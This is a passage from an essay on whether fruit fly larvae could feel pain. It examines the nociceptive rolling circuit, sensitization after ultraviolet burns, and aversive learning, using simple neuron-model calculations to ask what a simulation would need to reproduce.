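To test how the two senses combine, Ohyama and colleagues replaced the wasp with a loudspeaker and a warm plate. The speaker shook the larvae at 1,000 hertz. The plate, at 30 or 32°C, was too cool to hurt a normal larva, but these larvae had the heat-sensitive channel in their class IV neurons, so the warmth made their nociceptors fire as a sting would. The researchers counted how many larvae rolled at least once in the next 15 seconds.

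Vibration alone caused fast crawling and essentially no rolling. Activating the nociceptors alone made a fairly small share of larvae roll. Combining the two made many more larvae roll than the sum of the separate effects, and this effect grew as either the vibration or the warmth increased. Silencing the chordotonal neurons reduced this effect.

The circuit seems to combine vibration and nociceptive signals at more than one stage before they reach Goro. When the researchers strongly activated Basin-4, which receives both kinds of signal, 45 percent of larvae rolled. When they also activated Basin-1, which responds to vibration but not to the nociceptors, 70 percent rolled.

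Ohyama and colleagues call the effect of the two cues "super-additive", which may suggest that the larva does something cleverer than adding. A single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron shows that it need not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model Basin neuron has a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds and fires when its voltage V is 15 millivolts above rest, after which it resets. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by D millivolts, then

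V(t) = D(1 − e^(−t/τ))

and, if D is greater than 15, the time from reset to the next spike is

t = τ ln[D / (D − 15)]

If the nociceptors supply 10 millivolts and vibration supplies 8, neither input alone is enough to fire the neuron. Together they supply 18 millivolts, and the neuron fires every 20 × ln(18/3) ≈ 36 milliseconds, or about 28 times a second.

The model neuron only adds its two inputs, 10 and 8 millivolts. The result is super-additive because the neuron doesn't fire when the total is below its threshold of 15 millivolts. A worse injury could make it fire without vibration. If the nociceptors supplied 20 millivolts, the neuron would fire every 28 milliseconds, and adding vibration would shorten that interval to 15 milliseconds. A real larva also rolls in response to strong nociceptive cues alone.

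The same explanation may apply to Basin-4 itself. Its calcium signal rose more when both cues arrived together than would be expected from its responses to each cue alone. This would happen if calcium entered mainly when the neuron's activity passed some threshold, though other mechanisms could have the same effect.

### What combining the senses adds

Combining the two cues helps the larva even if the mechanism is simple. Sensors sometimes fire for no reason, but two different sensors seldom do so at once. If each gave a false alarm in one of every ten seconds, independently of the other, both would do so in only one second in a hundred. A larva that waits for both cues when the evidence is weak will waste less energy on rolling.

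A single model neuron can't reproduce everything the larva does. Vibration strong enough to supply 16 millivolts would make the neuron fire without a sting, whereas larvae in the experiment hardly ever rolled in response to vibration alone. A modeller could cap the effect of vibration, or add a second layer of neurons that combines the outputs of the first. Ohyama and colleagues compared such arrangements in a simple model and found that combining the senses at several levels could reserve rolling for the most threatening situations, those with either a strong nociceptive signal or weak signals from both senses.

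Combining the sting and vibration signals is a better way of choosing an action, but it gives no obvious reason to suspect pain. A car that sounds a warning only if a door is open and the engine is running also combines two signals, and more layers would let it handle more complicated combinations. The rolling circuit gives a sting a functional valence, since it makes the larva move away, and vibration can strengthen that effect. But vibration would strengthen it in the model neuron for the same reason, whether or not the neuron belonged to anything that could feel.

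Feinberg and Mallatt require more than two numbers and a threshold, because they think the senses must form an organized image. Key and colleagues reply that maps from different bodily senses also converge in a mammal's spinal cord, which they take to feel nothing. This seems a fair objection to the idea that converging maps are enough for feeling by themselves, but it is weaker against Feinberg and Mallatt's full view, which also requires complex learning.

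Key and colleagues also argue that if a neuron receives both noxious and other signals, its activity can't represent the experience of either one alone, which would count against the Basins. This is true of Basin-4 on its own, since the same firing might come from a bad sting or from a milder one with vibration. But Basin-1 responds only to the vibration. Neurons further along could compare the two and separate the nociceptors' contribution to Basin-4's activity from the vibration's, so the circuit as a whole can still carry the distinction.

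### How much of the larva a model can include

Published neuron counts for the larva differ partly because some cover more of the nervous system than others. Boivin and colleagues give about 15,000 for the whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, while Ohyama and colleagues give 10,000 for the nervous system. Key and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,000 for the early larval brain alone.

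The most exact figure comes from Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*. They mapped 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses in a newly hatched larva. Of these neurons, 2,536 belong to the brain, and the other 480 bring signals into it. The Transmitter's *Wiring map reveals how larval fruit fly brain converts sensory signals* describes the 3,016 as all the neurons in the central nervous system, but the map leaves out most of the nerve cord. A simulation of the brain map alone would therefore lack the Goro neurons, and would have nothing to make it roll. (The electron microscope images do cover the nerve cord, which is how Ohyama and colleagues could trace the rolling circuit in the same larva.)

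Winding and colleagues also wrote a program that sends signals through their map from chosen sensory neurons. Each signal passes from neuron to neuron at random, and a step is more likely where there are more synapses. Signals usually took three to six steps to reach the neurons that descend from the brain to the nerve cord. The program treats excitation and inhibition alike, so it can show which neurons a nociceptive signal might affect, but not whether the signal would make them fire more or less. That simplification is sensible for a study of wiring but falls well short for a model of escape, because it doesn't distinguish neurons that trigger rolling from neurons that prevent it.

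A simulation that combined the brain map with the nerve cord would still have to fill several gaps. About a third of the synapses that Winding and colleagues found don't run from an axon to a dendrite, the usual arrangement. Many run from one axon to another, where they might change what a neuron passes on without changing whether it fires. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has only one voltage, so it can't distinguish input to the axon from input to the dendrites. It also can't represent how vibration and nociceptive signals reach separate branches of Basin-2 and Basin-4.

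The model Basin neuron above is also silent at rest, whereas recordings show that larval neurons are often active without a stimulus. A fall in activity can itself drive behaviour, and the model neuron can't reproduce this because its activity starts at zero. *Mapping of action selection circuits from sensory input to descending neurons*, a conference abstract, describes 58 strains in which activating particular neurons caused movements such as rolling or crawling. For most of these neurons, inhibition caused the opposite action.

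The map also comes from a younger larva than most rolling experiments use. Those experiments use larvae in the third and last stage of growth, but the mapped larva was in the first stage, when larvae roll less in response to heat or to activation of their class IV neurons. First-stage larvae do roll when researchers stimulate the Basins, so the later part of the circuit already works. Winding and colleagues say the proportion of synapses a neuron receives from each partner stays stable as the larva grows. Even so, a perfect simulation of the mapped larva might roll less in response to a burn than the experiments suggest, and a programmer might mistake this for an error and change the simulation.

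A simulated body would also need more data. Each half-segment of the larva has about 30 muscles, and *Neural circuits driving larval locomotion in Drosophila* (Clark, Zarin and colleagues, 2018) listed the timing of each muscle during rolling among the open questions.

At 10°C or below, a larva pulls its head and tail towards its middle instead of rolling. Patel, Cardona and Cox (2025), in *Neural substrates of cold nociception in Drosophila larva*, traced this response from the class III neurons, which detect both gentle touch and harmful cold. These neurons connect to Basin-2, Basin-3, Basin-4 and DnB, and silencing the Basins or DnB reduced the contraction. A modeller therefore can't simply label the Basins "burn" or "sting", because neurons that help a larva roll away from heat also help it contract in response to cold, depending on what else is active. Modellers have simulated single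 cold-sensing neurons in some detail, but these models reproduce only how the sensor fires and leave out the circuit that selects the response.

### Must a brain predict itself to feel pain?

Key and colleagues deny that the larva feels pain, so they would expect even a complete simulation of it to feel none. They think pain requires internal models called *forward models*, circuits that learn to predict another circuit's output from its input.

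In the rolling circuit, let S be the signal from the nociceptors and R the response of the neurons that process it. A forward model would receive a copy of S and produce a prediction P₁ of what R will be. A separate comparator would then subtract one from the other:

P₁ = f₁(S)
E₁ = R − P₁

The error E₁ goes back to the forward model, which uses it to improve later predictions. The prediction also goes back to the original pathway and guides its response. Suppose the forward model predicts that a Basin neuron will fire 28 times a second, but inhibition holds it to 20. The error is −8, and if this keeps happening, the model lowers its prediction.

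One such model isn't enough for Key and colleagues. The human cerebellum uses forward models to control movement, yet people don't need a cerebellum to be aware. They therefore require a second model, outside the first, that predicts the first model's prediction:

P₂ = f₂(S, G)
E₂ = P₁ − P₂

G stands for information from the rest of the brain, such as what the animal is doing and what its other senses detect. The second model broadcasts its prediction widely. Key and colleagues regard all this as necessary for pain, but they say that nothing in the arrangement shows it has become conscious.

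They then look for these parts in the larva. They say that in the nerve cord "there is no parallel processing of noxious inputs" and nothing outside the circuit to monitor it, so there is no comparator. They accept that some dopamine neurons in the brain compare signals during learning, but argue that these neurons are part of the pathway they would have to monitor.

The claim about parallel processing is hard to accept as it stands, because Basins, DnB, A08n and Wave neurons all receive signals directly from class IV neurons, and the Basins alone have two routes to Goro. Key and colleagues cite some of this work, so they may mean only that no parallel path acts as a monitor, which could still be right. Goro receives signals by a short route and a longer one through the brain. The effects of the two routes seem to add, whereas comparing a response with a prediction would require subtracting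 one from the other. Silencing the A00c neurons reduces rolling, and activating them together with Basin-4 increases it.

The feedback neuron in the subesophageal zone is a more interesting candidate for a forward model because it collects information from the whole body and sends signals back to the pathway. However, its input seems to arrive through neurons that the Basins excite. It would therefore receive the circuit's output, whereas a forward model needs its own copy of the input. Ohyama and colleagues suggest that some of the feedback neurons have a simpler function, keeping the whole population's responses within a suitable range.

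The brain map is harder for Key and colleagues to explain, because it shows roughly the sort of connections a brain would need to predict its own sensory processing. Winding and colleagues found that 41 percent of the brain's neurons receive long-range input from neurons further along the path from sensors to muscles. Signals from one sense often reach the same output neuron by several paths of different lengths, and some loops sit inside other loops. Some neurons descending from the brain connect to interneurons close to the sensors in the nerve cord, where they probably adjust incoming signals.

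The larva's brain might have these loops for many reasons other than prediction. A loop can keep a signal going, damp it down or stop two actions from happening at once. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Complete synaptic-resolution connectome of an insect larval brain* notes that some artificial neural networks also contain nested loops, which help make up for having few layers. Finding in a wiring diagram that a neuron receives a copy of a signal doesn't show that the neuron has learned to predict anything.

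An experiment could help to tell the difference. Researchers could activate a larva's nociceptors while temporarily silencing its Basins, and record from a neuron they suspect of predicting the Basins' response. If the neuron carries a prediction, it should at first respond as usual, because its copy of the input is intact, and then respond less as the errors build up. If it only receives the Basins' output, it should stop responding immediately. Until someone finds a neuron that passes a test like this, Key and colleagues can fairly say that nobody has shown forward models of nociception in the larva, but not that the wiring rules them out.

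They partly concede this by calling their conclusion "defeasible" and presenting it as a challenge to people who claim to have evidence of insect pain, not as proof that insects feel none. They also leave out neuromodulators, arguing that these take seconds to act and pain is faster. That may be true of the first sharp pain of a burn, but an ache can last for hours, so slow-acting chemicals could matter a good deal to human pain.

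The argument's deeper weakness is its premise that pain requires forward models. Key and colleagues support this premise with evidence that damaging the human cortex, or disrupting its activity, changes what people feel. As with their argument about the worm, evidence from mammals doesn't settle what a very different brain would need to feel pain. It also doesn't show that the human circuits matter because they make predictions.

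Even if the premise is right, a programmer could easily add to a simulation what the larva is supposed to lack. Two small functions could learn to predict the simulated Basins' response and then each other's output, two subtractions could serve as comparators, and a line of code could send the result to every other part of the program. Few people would think these additions made the simulated burn hurt. Key and colleagues needn't think so either, because they propose only that forward models are necessary for pain. Finding them in a program would remove one objection to the claim that it was in pain, but wouldn't be positive evidence for that claim.

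## Sensitization after injury in fly larvae

After a burn, a warm shower may hurt, and a hot one may hurt more than usual. Fly larvae change in a similar way. An injured larva rolls away from heat it would previously have ignored, and rolls away sooner from heat that was already harmful. Biologists call this lasting increase in response *sensitization*.

Sensitization looks like better evidence of pain than a single escape, because it lasts for hours or days and seems to protect the animal while it heals. It is also very easy to add to a simulation. Its value as evidence of pain depends largely on where in the nervous system the change occurs.

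### Two kinds of hypersensitivity

Much of this research uses a method that Babcock, Landry and Galko (2009) introduced in *Cytokine Signaling Mediates UV-Induced Nociceptive Sensitization in Drosophila Larvae*. Researchers anaesthetize larvae and expose their backs to ultraviolet light. About 20 hours later, a stripe of skin cells along the back begins to die, according to *The insulin receptor regulates the persistence of mechanical nociceptive sensitization*. The class IV nociceptors seem to keep their shape even though the skin around them is badly damaged, as *RNA Sequencing Dataset of Drosophila Nociceptor Translatomic Response to Injury* notes. (The light has a wavelength of 254 nanometres, which the atmosphere blocks, so the injury isn't quite a sunburn.)

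The researchers then touch each larva with a heated probe for up to 20 seconds and record whether it rolls and how quickly. At 38°C, uninjured larvae react only as they would to a light touch. A day after the burn, about 70 percent of larvae roll at this temperature. This response to a formerly harmless stimulus is called *allodynia*.

*Hyperalgesia* is an exaggerated response to a stimulus that was already harmful. It peaks about 8 hours after the burn, when larvae touched at 45°C roll nearly twice as fast as uninjured ones. It is normally gone within 16 to 24 hours, as allodynia peaks.

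In medicine, both words describe what patients feel. Fly researchers use them to describe withdrawal behaviour, so they can say a larva has allodynia without knowing whether it feels pain.

### How a burn changes the nociceptors

Damaged skin cells release a protein called Eiger, the fly's version of tumour necrosis factor, which takes part in inflammation in mammals. Babcock and colleagues found that allodynia depends on Eiger and its receptor on the nociceptors, Wengen. Larvae that lack either protein still develop hyperalgesia, so the two kinds of hypersensitivity have partly separate causes.

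Babcock and colleagues traced the Eiger to dying skin cells, but sensitization may not require cell death. Jo, Im and colleagues (2017) report in *Drosophila caspase activity is required independently of apoptosis to produce active TNF/Eiger* that caspases, enzymes best known for dismantling dying cells, help make active Eiger by a route that doesn't require the cell to die. That would help explain why larvae become hypersensitive before their skin visibly breaks down.

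A second signal comes from other neurons. Im, Takle and colleagues (2015), in *Tachykinin acts upstream of autocrine Hedgehog signaling during nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila*, studied tachykinins, which are fly relatives of substance P, a signalling molecule in mammalian pain pathways. When they silenced the tachykinin gene in all neurons, the share of burned larvae responding at 38°C fell from 70 to about 20 percent. Uninjured larvae with the gene silenced responded normally at 45 and 48°C, so they could still detect heat and roll.

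Silencing the tachykinin gene in the nociceptors alone had no effect, but silencing the tachykinin receptor there reduced allodynia. The nociceptors therefore receive the signal from other cells. Im and colleagues think it comes from brain neurons whose axons run close to the nociceptors' axons in the nerve cord.

They also recorded from nociceptors in dissected larvae a day after the burn. In uninjured larvae, warming the preparation didn't raise the firing rate until about 39°C. In burned larvae, the rate began to rise at 31°C. Burning made little difference to larvae without working tachykinin receptors. Adding extra receptors to the nociceptors sensitized even uninjured larvae, which then rolled at temperatures above about 34°C. So at least part of allodynia is a change in the nociceptor itself, which persists after dissection.

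Tachykinin causes the nociceptor to release a protein called Hedgehog. The neuron responds to its own Hedgehog through a series of steps that ends at Painless, an ion channel involved in detecting heat. Nobody knows how the last step changes the channel. When Im and colleagues blocked the release of Hedgehog from the nociceptors, burned larvae showed less allodynia. Uninjured larvae became hypersensitive when the researchers made the nociceptors produce extra Hedgehog, but not when they made the skin or gut produce it. Earlier experiments had shown that hyperalgesia also depends on the Hedgehog pathway, whereas Eiger acts separately from it.

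Larvae also have a way of switching hyperalgesia off. Im, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Drosophila Insulin receptor regulates the persistence of injury-induced nociceptive sensitization*, silenced the insulin receptor in the larva's sensory neurons and tested the larvae at 43°C. Eight hours after the burn, these larvae were as hypersensitive as other burned larvae, but they were still hypersensitive at 24 hours, and more so at 42 hours. A high-sugar diet, which makes larvae resistant to insulin, also prolonged the hyperalgesia. Larvae whose insulin receptors were always active responded less 8 hours after the burn than uninjured larvae normally do.

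### Changes at the first synapse and beyond

An animal's history can also change what happens after a nociceptor fires. *Serotonergic Modulation Enables Pathway-Specific Plasticity in a Developing Sensory Circuit in Drosophila* (2017) helps locate the serotonin-driven change that makes larvae raised on noxious food roll less. Nociceptors and touch-sensitive neurons connect to some of the same second-order neurons, but the early noxious input altered only the signals from the nociceptors. If the second-order neurons had become harder to excite, signals from the touch neurons should have weakened too. The change therefore seems to be at the nociceptors' synapses, the first in the circuit.

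Repeated activation can instead strengthen the response. In *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly activated larvae's nociceptors. The larvae became more likely to roll and rolled more intensely, and the nociceptors stayed more active afterwards. This sensitization requires octopamine and involves a feedback loop between the nociceptors and the neurons that release octopamine. Its cause is therefore partly outside the nociceptors, although much of its effect is in them.

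Sensitization in larvae is short-lived, so researchers use adult flies to study chronic sensitization. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) amputated the right middle leg of adult flies and later put them on a hot plate in groups of ten. Uninjured flies rarely tried to jump away at 38°C but did so about three times a minute at 42°C. Injured flies behaved normally at 38°C for the first two days, but by the fifth day they were jumping more than uninjured flies. The effect peaked on the seventh day and lasted beyond the twenty-first. At 42°C the injury made no significant difference, so these flies had allodynia without measurable hyperalgesia.

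The stump can't explain this, because its sensory neurons degenerated and stimulating it produced no response. Khuong and colleagues found that the ventral nerve cord had lost about 40 percent of its inhibitory, GABA-releasing neurons, apparently because signals from the injured nociceptors had overexcited and killed them. Flies whose GABA neurons carried a protein that blocks caspases kept those neurons and didn't develop allodynia. When the researchers silenced particular GABA receptors in the nociceptors of uninjured flies, those flies also jumped at 38°C.

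This is good evidence that lost inhibition causes the hypersensitivity. The recordings of the escape circuit are weaker evidence. Stimulating the opposite, uninjured leg produced a response in the flight muscles that began 0.2 milliseconds sooner than in intact flies and lasted 0.2 milliseconds longer. These differences show that something in the central nervous system has changed, but they are so small that they can hardly explain by themselves why a fly jumps off a surface it used to tolerate.

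In *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026) repeated the amputation experiment. They found that allodynia also depends on astrocytes, non-neuronal support cells that surround synapses and influence them. Four days after the injury, calcium signalling surged in astrocytes throughout the nerve cord, then returned almost to normal. Flies didn't develop allodynia when either of two genes needed for this surge was silenced only in astrocytes. Forcing a calcium channel in the astrocytes to stay open made uninjured flies jump at 38°C about as often as injured ones. A simulation built only from a connectome would leave out this cause of the fly's hypersensitivity.

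### Lowering a threshold in a simulation

The simplest way to sensitize a model nociceptor is to lower the voltage at which it fires. In the formula used for the model Basin neuron, this means replacing the fixed threshold of 15 millivolts with an adjustable one, θ. The time between spikes is then

T = τ ln[D / (D − θ)]

where D is the input and τ is again 20 milliseconds. With an input of 10 millivolts and a threshold of 15, the neuron never fires. If the programmer lowers the threshold to 9, it fires every 20 × ln(10/1) ≈ 46 milliseconds, or about 22 times a second.

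These made-up numbers can be fitted roughly to the recordings from burned larvae. Suppose that the input rises by 0.75 millivolts for each degree of warming and reaches 15 millivolts at 39°C. A neuron with a threshold of 15 then starts firing just above 39°C, and one with a threshold of 9 just above 31°C. At the two temperatures that researchers use to test for allodynia and hyperalgesia, the model gives these results:

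| Probe | Input | Firing rate, threshold 15 mV | Firing rate, threshold 9 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38°C | 14.25 mV | silent | about 50 a second |
| 43°C | 18 mV | about 28 a second | about 72 a second |

So one change produces both kinds of hypersensitivity at the same time, but in real larvae hyperalgesia is over by the time allodynia peaks. A better model would need a second adjustable number, such as the rate at which the input rises with temperature above 39°C. If the programmer doubled that rate, the neuron would fire about 40 times a second at 43°C and stay silent at 38°C, which is hyperalgesia without allodynia. Each number would also need its own schedule for changing after the burn and recovering.

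Modeling the serotonin result requires a different adjustment. The model Basin neuron had a threshold of 15 millivolts and received 10 from the nociceptors and 8 from vibration. Raising its threshold to 19 would silence it, but would also make it less responsive to vibration. Weakening the nociceptors' synapses to supply 6 millivolts instead of 10 would silence the neuron without changing the effect of vibration. Weakening the synapses is also closer to what happens in larvae raised on noxious food.

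To model the injured adult, the programmer would remove some inhibition. If a neuron in the nerve cord receives 22 millivolts of excitation and 10 of inhibition, its net input is 12, which is below the threshold of 15, so it doesn't fire. Losing 40 percent of the inhibition raises the net input to 16, and the same excitation now makes the neuron fire about 18 times a second.

### Can one number make the difference?

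A very small change can determine whether something hurts a person, as with rare variants of the SCN9A gene. Key and colleagues give the example of naked mole-rats, whose altered ion channels make them insensitive to acid. An ion channel helps start a signal, but whether that signal leads to pain depends on the rest of the animal.

In the model nociceptor's equation, the time between spikes depends only on the ratio of the input D to the threshold θ. A sensitized neuron with a threshold of 9 millivolts and an input of 10 therefore fires at the same rate as a normal one with a threshold of 15 and an input of about 16.7. On the temperature scale above, those inputs correspond to about 32°C and 41°C. If nothing else in the program has changed, everything downstream of the nociceptors receives the same spikes in both cases and responds in the same way.

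So lowering the nociceptor's threshold can change which stimuli hurt a system that can already feel pain, but it can't give a system that ability. If the uninjured simulation feels nothing at 41°C, the burned one feels nothing at 32°C. But if the uninjured one would be in pain at 41°C, the lower threshold would make 32°C painful when it wasn't before the burn.

This argument doesn't cover changes deeper in the nervous system, such as a loss of inhibition in the nerve cord, where the same nociceptor spikes can have new effects. It is still hard to believe that the subtraction in the example above could turn a program that feels nothing into one that is in pain. But if an injury changed how a whole brain processed a signal, it would be less clear whether that change could produce pain, and a calculation with one neuron couldn't settle the question.

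### How far sensitization is evidence of pain

Sensitization often accompanies pain in humans, and flies share some of the molecules involved. These molecules have many other functions, which weakens the case that flies feel pain too. Tachykinins also regulate gut contractions and aggression in flies, and Hedgehog helps to build the body. The shared molecules suggest that the mechanism for adjusting nociceptors is old, but not that the adjustment has always come with a feeling.

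The stronger case comes from what sensitization does for the animal. A person with a burnt hand holds it away from things, and Babcock and colleagues describe heightened sensitivity in general as a way of protecting the injured site. But the larval experiments test only how a larva responds when a probe touches it, so they don't show whether it guards the wound when nothing is touching it. The amputated flies don't show guarding either, because they walked as fast as intact flies and their hypersensitivity was in the rest of the body, since the stump no longer responded.

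Khuong and colleagues suggest that the injured flies are in a "heightened state of vigilance", which could help a weakened animal survive. They point to squid, which make stronger escape responses to predators after an injury. This is a plausible account of why sensitization evolved. Vigilance would be more interesting than local sensitivity if it changed many behaviours at once, but the behavioural evidence in the flies is mostly that they jump away from a warm surface. A lower threshold for escape would benefit an animal whether or not it felt anything.

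*Drosophila as a Model to Study the Mechanism of Nociception* describes the use of flies to look for new painkillers. If a drug that relieves pain in people stopped a burned larva from rolling at 38°C, that would not show that the larva had been in pain, because the drug might only have kept its nociceptors from firing. In the tachykinin experiments, silencing the receptor in the nociceptors acts like a painkiller, reducing allodynia while leaving the normal response to dangerous heat intact. It does this by keeping the nociceptors from firing at lower temperatures, which would reduce rolling even in a larva that felt nothing. A drug would provide better evidence of pain if it left the nociceptors' firing unchanged and altered only what the larva was willing to do in response.

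Much of what researchers have found can also happen without a brain. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* explains that in mammals, sensitization can arise at the site of damage, in the spinal cord, or through signals descending from the brainstem. Spinal cords cut off from the brain can learn, in a simple way, to avoid a stimulus. The lab-grown assembloid also became more active when it carried an SCN9A variant that causes oversensitivity to pain.

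Nobody knows how much the insect brain controls sensitization. The tachykinin experiments suggest that it contributes, but they silenced the gene in every neuron, so they don't prove that the signal comes from the brain. Even if it does, a brain can send a chemical signal to a nociceptor without feeling anything, much as it can regulate the gut.

These are good reasons to treat ordinary sensitization as weak evidence. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* is fairly favorable to the idea that insects have emotional pain, but it doesn't list sensitization among the signs. It bases its case on other findings, including learned avoidance and changes in what an insect prioritizes after a noxious stimulus.

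### What a simulation would have to reproduce

Lowering a simulated nociceptor's threshold by hand reproduces the result of an injury without reproducing the injury. In a more faithful model, a simulated burn would release Eiger and tachykinin, these would change the nociceptors over several hours, and insulin signalling would return them to normal. Such a model could be very useful for predicting which drugs shorten hypersensitivity. But if these mechanisms only adjusted the nociceptors, the argument about equal spike trains would apply to both models, and the added biology would be no reason to think that the program was in pain.

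For sensitization to count as evidence of pain, the injury would have to change how the simulated animal as a whole responds to the same signal from its nociceptors. A burned larva might stay away from good food to avoid rubbing its back, or come to prefer food containing a drug that relieves the hypersensitivity when uninjured larvae show no such preference. These changes would be much harder to explain as adjustments to a sensor's sensitivity, though they would still be changes in functional valence and would not persuade someone who thinks that no program can feel pain.

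The ultraviolet experiments described here measured rolling and nociceptor activity, not choices like these. Before a modeller could include such choices, someone would need to find out whether real larvae make them.

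## Learning from punishment in the larval brain

Researchers have closely studied how larvae choose whether to approach an odour. A larva normally crawls towards many odours, but it may later avoid one that was accompanied by something harmful. More sensitive nociceptors can't explain this change, because the odour doesn't activate them.

### How an odour becomes a warning

The larva forms these memories in the mushroom body, a structure on each side of an insect's brain. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* (Weber, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) describes its three main kinds of neuron. One kind, the Kenyon cells, represents odours. There are about 110 of them on each side, and each odour activates only a few, so the combination of active cells identifies the odour.

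Dopamine neurons carry the teaching signal, which changes synapses so that the odour comes to predict reward or punishment. Only eight on each side of the brain reach the mushroom body. Four signal rewards such as sugar, and the other four, called DAN-c1, DAN-d1, DAN-f1 and DAN-g1, signal punishment. Each contacts its own stretch of the Kenyon cells' fibres, where the Kenyon cells also connect to one to three output neurons. Some output neurons promote approach and others avoidance.

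When an odour and a punishment arrive together, the active Kenyon cells detect the dopamine, and their synapses onto nearby output neurons weaken. The punishment neurons mostly act near output neurons that promote approach. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an odour drives approach with a strength of 10 and avoidance with a strength of 8, so the larva approaches. If training cuts the approach drive to 5, the larva turns away, even though its avoidance drive is still 8.

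Injury signals reach this circuit through neurons that also help the larva roll. Weber and colleagues describe experiments in which DAN-d1, DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 responded when light activated the nociceptors or the Basin neurons. In 2020, Claire Eschbach and colleagues traced the neurons that supply the mushroom body's dopamine neurons and found that the wiring is recurrent, with signals from the output neurons looping back to the dopamine neurons. According to the review *Frozen algorithms*, many of these dopamine neurons get over half their input from recurrent connections, some of which link the areas for reward and punishment. A dopamine neuron's activity can therefore depend on what the larva has already learned as well as on the injury.

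### Replacing the punishment with light

Researchers test what a single dopamine neuron contributes by switching it on with light while the larva smells an odour. Weber and colleagues found that activating either DAN-f1 or DAN-g1 could replace a punishment. The results for DAN-c1 and DAN-d1 were negative or unclear.

However, no single neuron seems to carry the whole punishment signal. When Weber and colleagues trained larvae with very salty food as the punishment, killing any one of the four neurons didn't affect learning. Killing DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 together weakened the memory after one round of training but not after three, and didn't affect learning about bitter quinine. Silencing DAN-g1 only during training weakened the memory slightly. *A pair of dopaminergic neurons DAN-c1 mediate Drosophila larval aversive olfactory learning* gives DAN-c1 a larger role, so the neurons' relative contributions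 aren't settled.

It is also less clear than it looks that these larvae learn to avoid the odour. In a common design, one group gets the odour and the light together (paired) and another gets them at separate times (unpaired). The researchers then count how many larvae end up on each side of a dish:

preference = (larvae on the odour side − larvae on the other side) / all larvae

memory score = (preference after paired training − preference after unpaired training) / 2

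Suppose the paired group has a preference of 0.2 and the unpaired group 0.6. The score is −0.2, which counts as an aversive memory. But if untrained larvae also have a preference of 0.2, the paired group has learned nothing, and the whole effect comes from the unpaired group, which has learned that the odour means safety.

In *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026) analysed the paired and unpaired groups separately. Activating DAN-d1, DAN-f1 or DAN-g1 alone made larvae like the odour more after unpaired training, but didn't make them like it less after paired training. Activating DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 together did both. Toshima and colleagues did this analysis after the experiments, on pooled data with small effects, so they could have missed a weak punishment memory. Still, activating a single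 neuron may replace a punishment in the usual score, which compares the two groups, without making the larva avoid anything it would otherwise have approached.

Learned avoidance can also depend on conditions during the test. Larvae trained with quinine avoided the odour only when the test dish contained quinine. One interpretation is that the memory guides an escape, and without quinine there is nothing to escape from. Toshima and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism for this behaviour, which might otherwise look like a sensible decision. After training with DAN-d1 or DAN-f1, larvae showed the memory only when the same neuron was active again during the test, so the output neurons may need both the learned signal and the dopamine signal.

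### When the punishment stops

An odour can also become attractive if it arrives just after a punishment. In *Aversive teaching signals from individual dopamine neurons in larval Drosophila*, Weiglein, Thoener and colleagues activated DAN-f1 and presented an odour for 30 seconds each in every round of training. When the odour began 10 seconds before the activation, larvae later liked it less than a comparison group that had received the odour and the activation about four minutes apart. When the odour began 30 seconds after the activation ended, they later liked it more, which is called relief learning. Activating DAN-d1 produced only the first effect.

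Keeping DAN-f1 active for three times as long strengthened neither the punishment memory nor the relief memory, so its switching on and off may matter more than how long it stays on. The relief memory had disappeared by five minutes after training, whereas the punishment memory was still detectable at ten. By contrast, *Memory decay and susceptibility to amnesia dissociate punishment- from relief-learning* (Diegelmann, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2013) reports that in adult flies trained with electric shocks, relief memory was stable for 75 minutes while punishment memory fell by half.

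Weiglein and colleagues begin by noting that punishment feels bad and relief from it feels good, but their experiments on larvae show only that the two have opposite effects on learning. People can also say what they think of a cue, and what they say doesn't always match these effects.

Andreatta, Mühlberger and colleagues (2010), in *A rift between implicit and explicit conditioned valence*, gave 101 volunteers moderately painful electric shocks and showed them yellow shapes. One group saw a shape eight seconds before each shock, and another saw one six seconds after. Later, bursts of loud noise made the volunteers blink. The first group blinked harder than average when its shape was on the screen, a sign of fear. The second group blinked less hard, as people do when they look at something pleasant, yet it rated its shape as more unpleasant than before training.

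The ratings are the weaker part of this result, because they didn't differ significantly from those of a control group that had seen its shape long before the shock. People may also have rated the shape by what they knew about it rather than how it made them feel. But if a person's reflex and report can contradict each other, a larva's approach to an odour is a poor guide to whether relief feels good to it.

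### A learning rule with a minus sign

A programmer can reproduce the basic punishment learning with a single rule:

Δw = η · x · (r − w · x)

Here x is 1 when the odour is present and 0 when it is absent. The weight w stores what the program has learned, so w · x is its prediction. The outcome r is −1 for a punishment and 0 if nothing happens. The learning rate η sets how much the weight changes each time. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and the prediction.

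With η = 0.5, and a program that has learned nothing yet, three pairings of odour and punishment give:

| Pairing | Prediction before | Error | Change in w | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.875 |

A simulated larva that moves away from any odour with a negative prediction will now avoid this one. If the odour then arrives without the punishment, r is 0 and the error is +0.875, so the prediction rises to about −0.44. *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila* (McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues, 2021) reports something comparable in adult flies, whose reward dopamine neurons become active when an expected punishment doesn't come.

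The rule can produce safety learning if the program also learns about the dish. Suppose earlier punishments have given the dish a weight of −0.5, and a new odour then arrives without punishment. Their combined prediction is −0.5, so the error is +0.5 and the odour's weight rises to +0.25. The rule alone can't produce relief learning, because it keeps no record of a punishment that has just ended. The programmer could add this by making r briefly positive, say +0.4, whenever a punishment stops. An odour that arrived at that moment would have a weight of +0.2 after one pairing.

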